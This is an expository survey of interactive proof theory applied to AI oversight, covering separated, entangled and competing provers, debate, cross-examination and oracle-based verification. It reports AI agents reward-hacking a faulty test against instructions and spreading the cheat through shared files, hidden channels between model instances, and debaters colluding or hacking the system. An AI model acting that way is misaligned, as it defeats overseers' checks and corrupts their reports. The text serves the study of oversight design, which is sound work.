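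Such provers win the clause-variable game on any formula whose clauses each contain three different variables. They choose at random among the four ways of making an odd number of the clause's three terms true, and the variable prover repeats the value chosen for its variable. The clause is then always true, and the two provers always agree on the variable's value. Each value on its own is equally likely to be true or false, so the variable prover learns nothing about which clause the other prover received.

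Ito proved that one round of questions to two no-signalling provers can establish exactly the claims in PSPACE. The class falls from NEXP because the best no-signalling strategy is easier to find. An ordinary strategy is a pair of functions, and finding the best pair can be as hard as any problem in NEXP. A no-signalling strategy is a table of probabilities that obey linear equations, so finding the best one means solving a linear program, which takes time polynomial in the table's size. The table is exponentially large, but Ito showed that polynomial memory is enough to approximate the best winning chance.

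The second prover is still useful because it reduces the number of rounds. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) notes that a single prover answering one message cannot handle every problem in PSPACE unless several complexity classes that theorists believe are different are equal.

Adding no-signalling provers can enlarge the class of problems whose answers they can prove, but adding only a few may not. Kalai, Raz and Rothblum (2013) showed in *How to Delegate Computations* that with polynomially many provers the class is EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. Holden and Kalai (2019) showed in *Non-Signaling Proofs with O(√log n) Provers are in PSPACE* that the class stays within PSPACE if the number of provers grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the input's length and the protocol's errors are negligible.

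No-signalling strategies matter even without exotic physics, because they appear when a verifier tries to use one machine as several provers. Kalai (2018), in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies*, describes a method due to Biehl, Meyer and Wetzel. The verifier encrypts each prover's question with a different key and sends them all to one machine, which computes the answers without decrypting the questions. The encryption guarantees only that each answer reveals nothing about the other questions, which doesn't rule out no-signalling strategies, where an answer can still depend on those questions. Dodis and colleagues constructed a protocol and an encryption scheme for which such cheating succeeds.

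Kalai, Raz and Rothblum proved that the method is safe if the original protocol is sound against no-signalling provers, and they built such a protocol for every deterministic computation. For a computation of $t$ steps on an input of length $n$, the verifier runs in time $n$ times a power of $\log t$, and the prover runs in time polynomial in $t$. The result is an argument rather than a proof, because a prover that could break the encryption could cheat.

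### Entangled provers

Entanglement can help both cheating and honest provers. Cleve and colleagues show how it helps cheating provers with a three-by-three grid of zeros and ones in which every row must have an even sum and every column an odd sum. No such grid exists, because the total would have to be even when added by rows and odd when added by columns. The conditions can be written as a formula with 24 clauses, and every assignment violates at least one. Provers without entanglement therefore win the clause-variable game on this formula with probability at most 71/72, but entangled provers can win every time.

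This example also defeats the consistency check used when two provers replace a written table, so the original proof of MIP = NEXP does not cover entangled provers. In 2012, Ito and Vidick showed that the particular games in that proof are sound even against entangled provers, who can therefore prove at least everything in NEXP.

They can in fact prove far more. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP\*=RE*, proved that

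$$\mathsf{MIP}^* = \mathsf{RE},$$

where $\mathsf{MIP}^*$ is the class for entangled provers. RE contains the problems for which a computer can eventually confirm every "yes" answer, though it may run forever when the answer is "no". One of them is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, and no algorithm solves it in every case. Ji and colleagues turn any program into a game that entangled provers can win with certainty if the program stops and with probability at most 1/2 if it doesn't.

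The proof that MIP* = RE uses a compression procedure that turns a game about $2^n$ steps of a program into one whose verifier does only about as much work as it would for $n$ steps. Applying the procedure to its own output removes the limit on the number of steps. There is no fixed limit on how much entanglement the honest provers may need, so the theorem does not establish whether anyone could build them.

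| What the provers share | Best chance in the CHSH game | Claims they can prove |
|---|---:|---|
| A plan and random bits | 0.75 | NEXP |
| Entangled particles | about 0.854 | RE |
| Any no-signalling correlation | 1 | PSPACE with two provers and one round, EXP with polynomially many provers |
| Free communication | 1 | PSPACE |

The class of problems that can be verified depends even on how entanglement is described mathematically. Ji and colleagues assume that each prover measures its own separate system. *MIPco=coRE* (2025) assumes only that the order of the two provers' measurements doesn't matter, and the class becomes coRE, the problems for which a computer can eventually confirm every "no" answer.

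### Channels between model instances

For copies of a network on ordinary computers, the practical risk is communication. Two instances can exchange information without a direct connection, for example through:

- a memory that keeps notes from one conversation and supplies them to another
- files that one instance can write and the other can read, including file names
- tools whose output depends on what another instance did, such as a shared database or search history
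- transcripts that show one instance the other's questions or answers, including answers that the verifier quotes in a later question.

Soundness depends on both what the provers share and when they share it. Leaking the current question can destroy soundness. Seeing the transcript of a finished round does not weaken the bound if the next round uses fresh questions, as Babai and colleagues pointed out for provers who talk between rounds. The same concern applies when a verifier resets a single model between questions to make it act like several separated provers. Guan and colleagues warn that their protocol is not sound if the model can use outside storage that the reset does not erase.

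Shared files can also change how models behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. They could honestly accept the failure or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer, even though the instructions forbade this.

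Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and marked it as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats also cheated.

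The cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem in the same networks, no agent cheated.

The size of the effect depended on the model and on how much information passed between agents. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

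The behaviour of these agents does not contradict the theorem. They were not provers under questioning, and soundness already assumes that provers use the best cheating strategy available, so provers cannot exceed the bound by learning a cheat from a teammate. The results matter more for people who rely on measured error rates, because a 7% error rate for agents working alone is a poor guide to what the same agents will do with a shared file.

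### Agreement is not a proof

Asking two models the same question and trusting the answer if they agree does not give the soundness of a multi-prover proof. Two copies of a network could both wrongly say that the eight-clause formula from the earlier example is satisfiable. A verifier that accepts whenever both provers say "yes" has a soundness error of 1, because cheating provers can agree in advance to say "yes".

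In the clause-variable game, the provers' answers must agree with each other and satisfy the clause the verifier picks. If both provers answer "false" for every variable, their answers always agree, but they lose when the verifier picks the one clause that this assignment violates. To win every time, they would need an assignment that satisfies every clause, and none exists when the claim is false. Kalai attributes the power of two-prover proofs to the difficulty of cheating consistently.

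A vote among models relies on the models making different mistakes. If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they are identical copies. A multi-prover proof does not need independent errors, because its bound holds even if the provers have planned every answer together.

In practice, different language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two sets of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the other, where it would give 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

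Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers are tempting to almost every model. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) adjusted for this by estimating how attractive each wrong answer was to other models. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still shared more errors than this baseline predicted. On a scale where 0 is the baseline and 1 is the maximum, the excess averaged 0.167 for pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.086 for the least similar pairs. Shared errors on tempting answers are still a problem for anyone relying on a vote among models, even though this measure adjusts for them.

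Researchers express the effect on a panel of $n$ judges as a number of effective votes,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models had a correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges with a correlation of 0.36 were worth about 2.6 votes. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could bring the total above 2.8.

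Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *SynthAVE* found an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the correlation was about the same whether or not two judges came from the same provider. The *SynthAVE* panel included versions of a model that differed only in their prompts, which may explain part of its larger gap. A model's confidence does not reliably reveal shared errors. In a small sample of 46 hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence.

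A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions about Colombian law correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the votes alone did not show which one.

Voting helps when the judges' errors are different enough. The *SynthAVE* panel did better than any of its judges, and *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that consensus among independently trained models can outperform models trained to score each step of a solution. These results measure average accuracy on test questions, so they don't limit how often a panel would accept a false claim chosen to fool it.

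## Provers who argue against each other

A verifier can also set two provers against each other, with one arguing that the claim is true and the other that it is false. One gains exactly when the other loses, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. The provers therefore do not have to be kept apart, and each may hear everything the other tells the verifier.

In 1981, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied contests in which two players with unlimited computing power take turns writing messages. After polynomially many rounds, a polynomial-time referee reads the transcript and names the winner. They called this alternation and proved that such contests decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) traces a long line of research back to that theorem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018)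 proposed training AI systems to play the same kind of game in front of a human judge, and called it debate.

### A formula as a game

A quantified formula puts "there is" or "for every" in front of each of its variables, and the order matters. Let $x$ and $y$ each be true or false. "For every $y$ there is an $x$ that differs from it" is true, since $x$ can be the opposite of $y$. "There is an $x$ that differs from every $y$" is false, because $y$ can take the same value as $x$.

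Two provers, Alice and Bob, can play any such formula as a game. They go through the variables from left to right. Alice picks the values of the "there is" variables, Bob picks the values of the "for every" variables, and Alice wins if the formula comes out true. In the first example Bob has to pick first, and Alice wins by picking the opposite. In the second Alice has to pick first, and Bob wins by copying her. In general, the formula

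$$\exists x_1\, \forall y_1 \cdots \exists x_n\, \forall y_n\; \varphi(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_n, y_n)$$

is true exactly when Alice has a strategy that beats every reply, because that is what the quantifiers mean. The verifier only has to substitute the final values and evaluate $\varphi$.

Every problem in PSPACE fits this pattern. Take a computation that uses 100 bits of memory, counting its place in the program. The memory has $2^{100}$ possible states, so if the computation ever accepts, it does so within $2^{100}$ steps, since otherwise it would repeat a state and loop forever. Alice claims that it accepts, and writes down the state halfway through. Bob picks the half he disputes, Alice writes down the state halfway through that half, and so on. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the verifier checks. If Alice's claim is true, she can always write the true state, and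 Bob never finds a false half. If her claim is false, at least one half is false whatever she writes, and Bob picks a false one.

No debate can go beyond PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can work out who wins, as it can in the town game. So

$$\mathsf{DEBATE} = \mathsf{PSPACE},$$

where DEBATE is the class of problems that a polynomial-time verifier can settle by listening to two competing provers who play as well as possible. If the number of messages is fixed, the class is smaller. One message from Alice gives NP, and each extra message adds a level to what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy.

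A single prover can establish every claim in PSPACE, so adding an opponent does not enlarge the class of provable claims. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* describes Shamir's single-prover proof as a debate in which one side plays random strings. A real opponent makes the verifier's work simpler. The verifier tosses no coins and makes no errors under optimal play. It also needs no arithmetization, so the theorem still holds when the computation consults an oracle such as human judgment.

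Irving and colleagues illustrate the halving game by counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She must split her total between the two halves, so she claims four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first count is right, so Bob disputes the second. Alice splits it into two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes the first count. She then claims one prime in each of the pairs 9–10 and 11–12, and Bob disputes the first pair. She now has to say which of 9 and 10 is prime, chooses 9, and loses when the verifier divides it by 3. For all the numbers up to $2^{100}$, the debate takes 100 such splits, and the verifier does some addition and checks whether one number is prime.

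A debate transcript is weaker evidence than a proof. If Bob had disputed the wrong half, the judge would have accepted Alice's false total. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* states that the answer is correct if the debaters play optimally, but not necessarily that the judge could confirm it. If the judge must be able to confirm the answer alone, debate can solve only problems in NP.

### Refereed games

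In the 1990s theorists varied what the provers know and how much the verifier reads. Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor proved a counterpart of the PCP theorem for debates, in which the verifier reads only a fixed number of bits, however long the debate is. The provers have to encode their moves so that the verifier can tell who won from a few bits chosen at random.

In a refereed game, the verifier can exchange private messages with each prover, so neither prover knows what the other has heard or said. Feige and Kilian showed that one-round games of this kind decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, while games with polynomially many rounds decide exactly those in EXP. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, the second result again uses arithmetization, and Koller and Megiddo proved that these games cannot decide problems outside EXP.

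Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, also considered players with imperfect recall, who forget some of what they have heard and said. If only the prover defending the claim has imperfect recall, the class grows to NEXP. Like separating the provers, forgetting keeps a prover from adapting its answers to earlier questions.

### Debate between AI systems

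In the version for AI systems, both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which debater gave more true and useful information. After training, users can take a model's answer without running the debate.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters advise someone on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument and leaves out everything else about the two places. A short debate like this can represent a huge tree of possible arguments only if both debaters choose their strongest available argument at every turn.

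The proposal depends on an assumption about judges, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues call this an empirical question and tested it on a very small problem, identifying handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The judge was a neural network that saw only four or six pixels of each image. It had learned to name digits from randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke, and it was right 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six.

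Two players who could see the whole image then took turns choosing a pixel to reveal. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the liar could pick misleading ones. The judge chose between the two digits. For each image, the liar tried all nine false digits, and the honest player had to beat every one.

| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar names its digit first | Debate, liar may change its digit |
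|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The honest player won much more often when the liar had to commit to one digit at the start. Without that rule, the liar could adapt the lie to the pixels already revealed, and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. With four pixels and the honest player moving first, the honest player then won only 51.0% of the time. Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because the players could reveal only pixels on the pen stroke, so the honest player could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

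The experiment shows that a weak judge can gain a lot from an argument between two better-informed players, but not that training produces honest debaters. The players were a search program rather than neural networks. The program tried 10,000 continuations per move with full access to the judge, and the experimenters decided which side would be honest. Repeating the debate would not reliably eliminate the remaining 11.1% error rate, because the judge would misclassify the same pixels in the same way.

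### Cross-examination

Debate cannot go beyond PSPACE because the debaters can argue only about things they can describe to the verifier. The halving game works only if the memory state fits in a message. If the state is exponentially long, Alice can describe it only loosely, so she can interpret her description one way when Bob challenges the first half of the computation and another way when he challenges the second.

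Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a similar problem in *Writeup*. At OpenAI in 2019, they had people debate physics puzzles, including one in which an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone, whose displacement does increase, if the opponent questioned the increase, and the ice and air together if the opponent questioned the overflow. Judges often failed to notice the switch, and the honest debater had few words to spend explaining it.

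Their remedy was cross-examination. A debater may put a question to a copy of its opponent, restored to an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what happened afterwards, so it cannot shape its answer to suit the current line of attack. The honest debater can ask whether "the iceberg" includes the air, then attack whichever step the answer makes false. If different copies give different answers, it can show the judge the contradiction. (With human debaters, who cannot be copied, Barnes and colleagues had to approximate this by replaying parts of the debate.)

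This addition extends debate to NEXP. Suppose Alice claims that a formula with exponentially many clauses, like the one describing the tiled floor, is satisfiable.

1. Bob names a clause.
2. The verifier asks three separate copies of Alice, none of whom has heard Bob's choice, for the values of the clause's three variables.
3. It accepts if those values make the clause true.

No copy sees another's question, so if the copies always give the same answer to the same question, their answers form a table with one value for each variable. When the formula is unsatisfiable, every such table violates some clause, and Bob names one. Because Bob finds the violated clause, the verifier checks only three values and doesn't need the sum-check and low-degree tests used in the proof that MIP = NEXP.

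Alice's copies might instead toss coins before they answer. Bob can then take the more likely answer for each variable and name a clause that these answers violate. The verifier asks 20 copies about each of the clause's three variables and rejects if any two disagree about the same variable. For Alice to pass, all 20 copies must give the less likely answer for at least one variable, which happens with probability at most $3 \times 2^{-20}$, or about three in a million.

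Bob has to know how Alice's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues assume that he does, because both debaters are copies of the same model, so each knows whatever the other knows. If Alice's copies could all choose the same table using a secret random seed, Bob would not know where to look. They also suspect that the game has no stable solution, because each debater must be predictable to its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, even though all of them are the same model. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates must make the same move but cannot secretly agree on it beforehand.

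### How little the verifier has to read

A human judge has limited time, so how much of a debate the judge must read matters more than how long the debate is. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the transcript together, that a verifier must read to settle a question correctly.

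Their main protocol concerns a computation written as a circuit, a network of gates in which each gate computes one bit from two others. Alice claims the output is 0, and Bob claims it is 1.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob points to one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs, or to the output gate if Alice has written 1 there.
3. The verifier reads Bob's pointer, the value of that gate and the values of its two inputs, and checks that one gate.

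If Alice is right, she writes the true values and Bob has nothing to point to. If she is wrong, she cannot make every gate follow from its inputs and still end with 0, because gates that all follow from their inputs give the true output, which is 1. Somewhere she must have written, for example, that 1 and 1 makes 0. Pointing to one gate among $s$ takes $\log_2 s$ bits, so the verifier reads

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

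bits in all. For a circuit of $2^{20}$ gates, about a million, that comes to 23 bits. Doubling the circuit adds one more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this technique cross-examination too, although it uses no copies of a prover.

The same trick reduces how much the verifier must read in longer debates. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every gate of the verifier's own check, and Bob points to one error in it. Because the check has polynomial size, Bob needs only $O(\log n)$ bits to identify the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems a verifier can settle by reading $O(\log n)$ bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomially long hint for each input length. The verifier cannot do much better, because by reading $\ell$ bits it can reach at most $2^\ell$ different places, even if it chooses each bit based on the earlier ones. If the answer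 depends on all of a million input bits, it must therefore read about 20 bits. Tossing coins reduces this number by at most a few.

This lower bound is consistent with the earlier result of Condon and colleagues. Their verifier reads a fixed number of bits of the debate, but that number excludes the bits it reads from the input.

The 23 bits don't include the debaters' work. Alice writes roughly a million values, and Bob has to find the wrong one. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the logarithmic bound still holds when the debaters are limited or when the verifier is itself a large language model. Real debaters may also be unable to find an existing flaw.

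### Who has to be honest

The gate protocol shows how much debate asks of the provers. If Alice writes a false value and Bob fails to object, the verifier accepts a false answer, and it will do so every time, however often the debate is repeated with the same two provers. With separated provers, soundness holds even if both lie. For a false claim $x$, their guarantee is

$$\text{for all } P_1^*, P_2^*: \quad \Pr[V \text{ accepts } x] \le \varepsilon_s,$$

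whereas the guarantee for debate is

$$\text{there is a } B \text{ such that for all } A^*: \quad V \text{ rejects } x.$$

The strategy $B$ helps only if a prover plays it. The provers in a debate need not be kept apart, but one of them must argue for the truth as well as it can be argued.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate may be unrealistic because it needs two models with the right incentives and equal abilities, and one of them has to be truthful. The last requirement worries them most. They propose returning to a single prover for computations that can tolerate a few wrong answers from the oracle.

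Proponents reply that the reward is meant to make the debaters honest. Irving and colleagues reward each debater for winning, rather than assigning either one to tell the truth. Whenever one lies, the other can gain by exposing the lie, so if lies are easier to refute than to defend, both do best by being honest. They reject rewarding both debaters for honesty, because the trainers have no independent test for it and the two could agree on a consistent set of lies. To make the debaters equally able, they suggest using the same network on both sides and training it by playing against itself.

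Barnes and colleagues use the same reasoning when they tell their judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and to accept whatever both sides agree on. They concede that this assumption may be false. But they argue that if honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, optimal debaters will be honest, so it hardly matters how the judge would treat two dishonest debaters.

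That answers the objection for debaters who play optimally, which no practical system does. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters close to the optimum will also be honest, but they call this "far from a solid argument". They also warn that once both debaters learn to be honest, they could forget how to refute lies because they no longer encounter any, and the first to lie again would then win. Barnes and colleagues add that if the judge rewards only complete honesty, a model gains little by becoming slightly more honest, which could make honest play hard to learn.

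Using one network for both sides makes the debaters equally strong, but it also gives them the same blind spots, a problem that separated provers do not face. An error that neither copy can see goes unchallenged. A zero-sum reward also does not guarantee a zero-sum contest if the models can gain something outside the debate. Irving and colleagues mention a debater that hacks the system so that both sides win from then on. They hope its opponent would report the attempt in order to win the debate, but an opponent that expects to share the gains has less reason to do so, and the judge could not distinguish its silence from a lack of objections.

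## Proofs that depend on human judgment

Suppose an AI system drafts a long legal contract, and a law firm wants to know whether every passage is sound. The standard is what an experienced lawyer would say after reading it, which no formula defines. Chen and colleagues use this example to explain why the classical theorems do not apply directly to overseeing AI. IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP both assume that the whole computation can be written down, but here part of it is the lawyer's judgment. The same difficulty arises when an answer depends on a laboratory experiment or on a database too large to read.

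### Oracles and relativization

Theorists model the lawyer, the experiment or the database as an oracle $O$, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Each question counts as one step of computation, however hard the question is, and the same question always gets the same answer. The provers and the verifier can all consult the oracle.

A theorem relativizes if it remains true when all parties have access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. For IP = PSPACE, this would mean that $\mathsf{IP}^O = \mathsf{PSPACE}^O$ for every $O$, where the superscript means that every machine in the definition has access to $O$. Most theorems about complexity relativize. In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow reviewed nearly two decades of results and found that the only exceptions were some results on interactive proofs.

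Neither IP = PSPACE nor MIP = NEXP relativizes. In *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved that if coin tosses decide the oracle's answers, then $\mathsf{IP}^O$ is smaller than $\mathsf{PSPACE}^O$ with probability 1, and they extended the result to separated provers. Their example is deciding whether the oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of the $2^n$ questions of length $n$. A machine with little memory can ask the questions one by one and track whether the count is odd or even, but a polynomial-time verifier can ask only a tiny fraction of them. Any answer it has not checked could change the result.

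Oracle results once misled theorists. In 1986 Fortnow and Sipser built an oracle relative to which some claims that no solution exists have no interactive proof, and they conjectured that the same was true without an oracle. Three years later, the sum-check protocol showed that the conjecture was false. Fortnow concluded that an oracle result shows which proof techniques will fail, and that theorists should not use random oracles to guess what is true without them. In AI oversight, however, the oracle represents a real part of the computation, so a theorem that fails with an oracle does not cover the contract.

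### Where arithmetization breaks down

A contract with four passages shows the problem. Each passage has a two-bit label $(u,v)$, and $O(u,v)$ is 1 if the lawyer rejects the passage and 0 otherwise. The claim that every passage is sound then means that the four values add up to 0. To check this sum with the sum-check protocol, the verifier must itself work out the value at a random point such as $(5,7)$, but the lawyer can't supply that value because the contract has no passage $(5,7)$ to read.

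The multilinear extension does assign a value to that point:

$$\tilde O(5,7) = 24\,O(0,0) - 28\,O(0,1) - 30\,O(1,0) + 35\,O(1,1).$$

To compute it, the verifier needs the lawyer's verdict on all four passages, so the protocol has saved no questions. With a million passages, it would need a million verdicts. A prover could supply the number, but the verifier would have no efficient way to check it. The low-degree test can show that the prover's values fit some multilinear function, but not that the function matches what the lawyer would say.

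### What competing provers restore

DEBATE = PSPACE does relativize, because the verifier in a debate evaluates the disputed formula only at true and false, where the oracle gives answers. Competing provers can also replace the classical designs for larger classes. Without an oracle, PSPACE takes one prover, NEXP takes two separated provers, and RE takes two entangled provers. With an arbitrary oracle, PSPACE takes two competing provers, and NEXP takes two competing provers who can cross-examine copies of each other. For RE, the competing provers must also be able to commit to a table of unlimited size and exchange pointers to places in it. The RE design is only a curiosity, since no computer has unlimited memory. All three designs with competing provers require one prover to argue for the truth.

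Chen and colleagues report that the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute considers a result on interactive proofs relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes, meaning that it holds with every oracle. This is a heuristic, not a theorem. It does not apply where the verifier is a program that anyone can write down, as in checking a SAT solver's refutation, because arithmetization is then available. It may also be too strict for oracles with some known structure, since a result that relativizes must hold even with an oracle that answers at random. Relativization is also not enough by itself. An oracle can represent the limits of human judgment, but a debate may also fail because the debaters cannot find a flaw.

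### Why the verifier cannot skip questions

With a single prover, the difficulty extends to every technique, not just arithmetization, as Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) showed in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*. The ROM is the random oracle model, in which the oracle's answers are random but fixed. They proved that some computations of $t$ steps require the verifier to ask the oracle on the order of $t$ questions, about as many as it would need to do the computation alone. This holds even with extra rounds of interaction, and even if the verifier settles for an argument instead of a proof.

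The proof uses computations whose output depends on every answer. Suppose the claim is that a lawyer would reject an odd number of passages out of 1,000. A cheating prover picks one passage at random, reverses the lawyer's verdict on it, and otherwise follows the honest strategy, so it defends the wrong answer. The verifier can detect this only by asking the lawyer about that passage. If it asks about 100 passages, it misses the false verdict 90% of the time, and everything it sees is then consistent with an honest prover.

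In general, a verifier that asks $q$ questions about $t$ answers has a soundness error of at least

$$\varepsilon_s \ge 1 - \varepsilon_c - \frac{q}{t},$$

where $\varepsilon_c$ is the completeness error. Even if both errors may be as high as 1/3, the verifier has to ask at least a third of the questions. Separated provers would do no better, because they could agree beforehand on which verdict to falsify.

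A competing prover avoids this limit by pointing to the false verdict, so the verifier has to ask the lawyer only one question. The other known ways to avoid it don't require an honest competitor, but each restricts the oracle or the computation.

### Low-degree oracles

One way to handle the oracle's missing answer at $(5,7)$ is to let the verifier also query a low-degree extension of the oracle, a polynomial of low degree that agrees with the oracle wherever the oracle has an answer. *Algebrization* showed that IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP hold again with this added access.

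Chen and colleagues turned this idea into an efficient protocol with one prover. The prover commits to two polynomials, $G$ for the questions that the computation asks and $F$ for the answers, and shows that these answers lead to the claimed output. The verifier picks a random point $u$ and asks the oracle a single question to check that

$$F(u) = O(G(u)).$$

If even one recorded answer is false, the two sides are distinct low-degree polynomials, so they differ at almost every point. One question is therefore enough, no matter how many the computation required.

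The protocol is an argument, because its commitments rely on cryptography. It also needs a trusted party to evaluate the extended oracle. A database operator could do this but a lawyer could not, and even the operator would generally need every entry to compute a value such as $\tilde O(5,7)$. Chen and colleagues regard the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, which might one day include some kinds of human judgment.

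### Signed answers

In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) leave the oracle's answers unchanged but attach a digital signature to each. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The protocol has three steps.

1. The prover runs the computation and collects a signed answer to every question.
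2. It keeps the record to itself and proves to the verifier that it holds a record in which every step is correct and every signature is valid.
3. The verifier checks this proof without asking the oracle anything.

The claim in the second step involves no oracle, because checking a signature is an ordinary computation. Existing succinct arguments can therefore prove it, assuming nobody can find two files with the same cryptographic fingerprint. The method works for every oracle computation, including the odd-or-even one, because a false verdict would require a forged signature.

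Signed answers require the verifier to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the key secret. A physician could sign medical judgments, a laboratory its measurements, and trusted hardware the answers from a database. Signatures help a verifier who has no access to the expert, but they do not save the expert any time. The prover cannot sign a prediction of what the expert would say, so the expert has to read every passage that the computation queries.

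### Proofs that keep the evidence secret

Chiesa and colleagues were mainly interested in privacy. An employer may need to know that a worker is fit to work at heights without seeing the worker's medical records. A drug developer may want to convince a partner that a molecule passes certain tests without revealing its structure. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. Zero-knowledge proofs exist for a very wide range of ordinary computations, but Chiesa and colleagues proved that they cannot exist for all oracle computations, even if the verifier can run for much longer than the computation itself.

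We can picture their proof as a table with a row for each possible molecule and a column for each test. With $m$ tests there are $2^m$ molecules, and a coin toss decides each result. The claim is that at least one molecule passes all the tests. With 20 tests and about a million molecules, the claim is false in about 37% of such tables.

In those cases, a cheating prover can pick a molecule at random, pretend that it passed every test, and then follow the honest strategy. A verifier that never tests this molecule sees exactly what it would see if the claim were true. To catch the cheater, the verifier has to test the molecule, which requires knowing its structure. A sound protocol therefore reveals the secret structure to the verifier even when the prover is honest. If the table is large enough, the verifier could not have found the molecule on its own.

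Debate does not avoid this limit. If both provers know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the verifier. If only one knows it, the opponent and the verifier can be treated as a single verifier, and the same proof shows that they must learn the secret. Signed answers avoid the limit because they let the partner check, without submitting the molecule again, that the laboratory vouched for a result.

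### Spot-checking a robust computation

The remaining approach requires the computation to be $\varepsilon$-robust, meaning that its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. Chen and colleagues showed that a single untrusted prover is enough for such computations.

The prover writes down an answer to every question that the computation asks, then proves that these answers lead to the claimed output. If the output is false, more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers must be false, because a smaller number could not have changed it. The verifier picks $k$ answers at random and puts those questions to the oracle. The chance that it finds nothing wrong is at most

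$$(1-\varepsilon)^k \le e^{-\varepsilon k},$$

so it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ questions, however many the computation asked.

Suppose a company has 100,000 customer complaints, and an AI system claims that a human reviewer would uphold more than half of them, but the reviewer would uphold only 40,000. To support its claim, the system must mark as upheld at least 10,001 complaints that the reviewer would reject, so more than 10% of its answers are false. If the reviewer checks 66 complaints chosen at random, the chance of missing every false answer is below 0.001. A sample of 66 would still be enough for ten million complaints in the same proportions.

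The verifier needs more checks as the true result approaches the threshold. It needs 688 if the reviewer would uphold 49% of the complaints, and 6,905 if the reviewer would uphold 49.9%.

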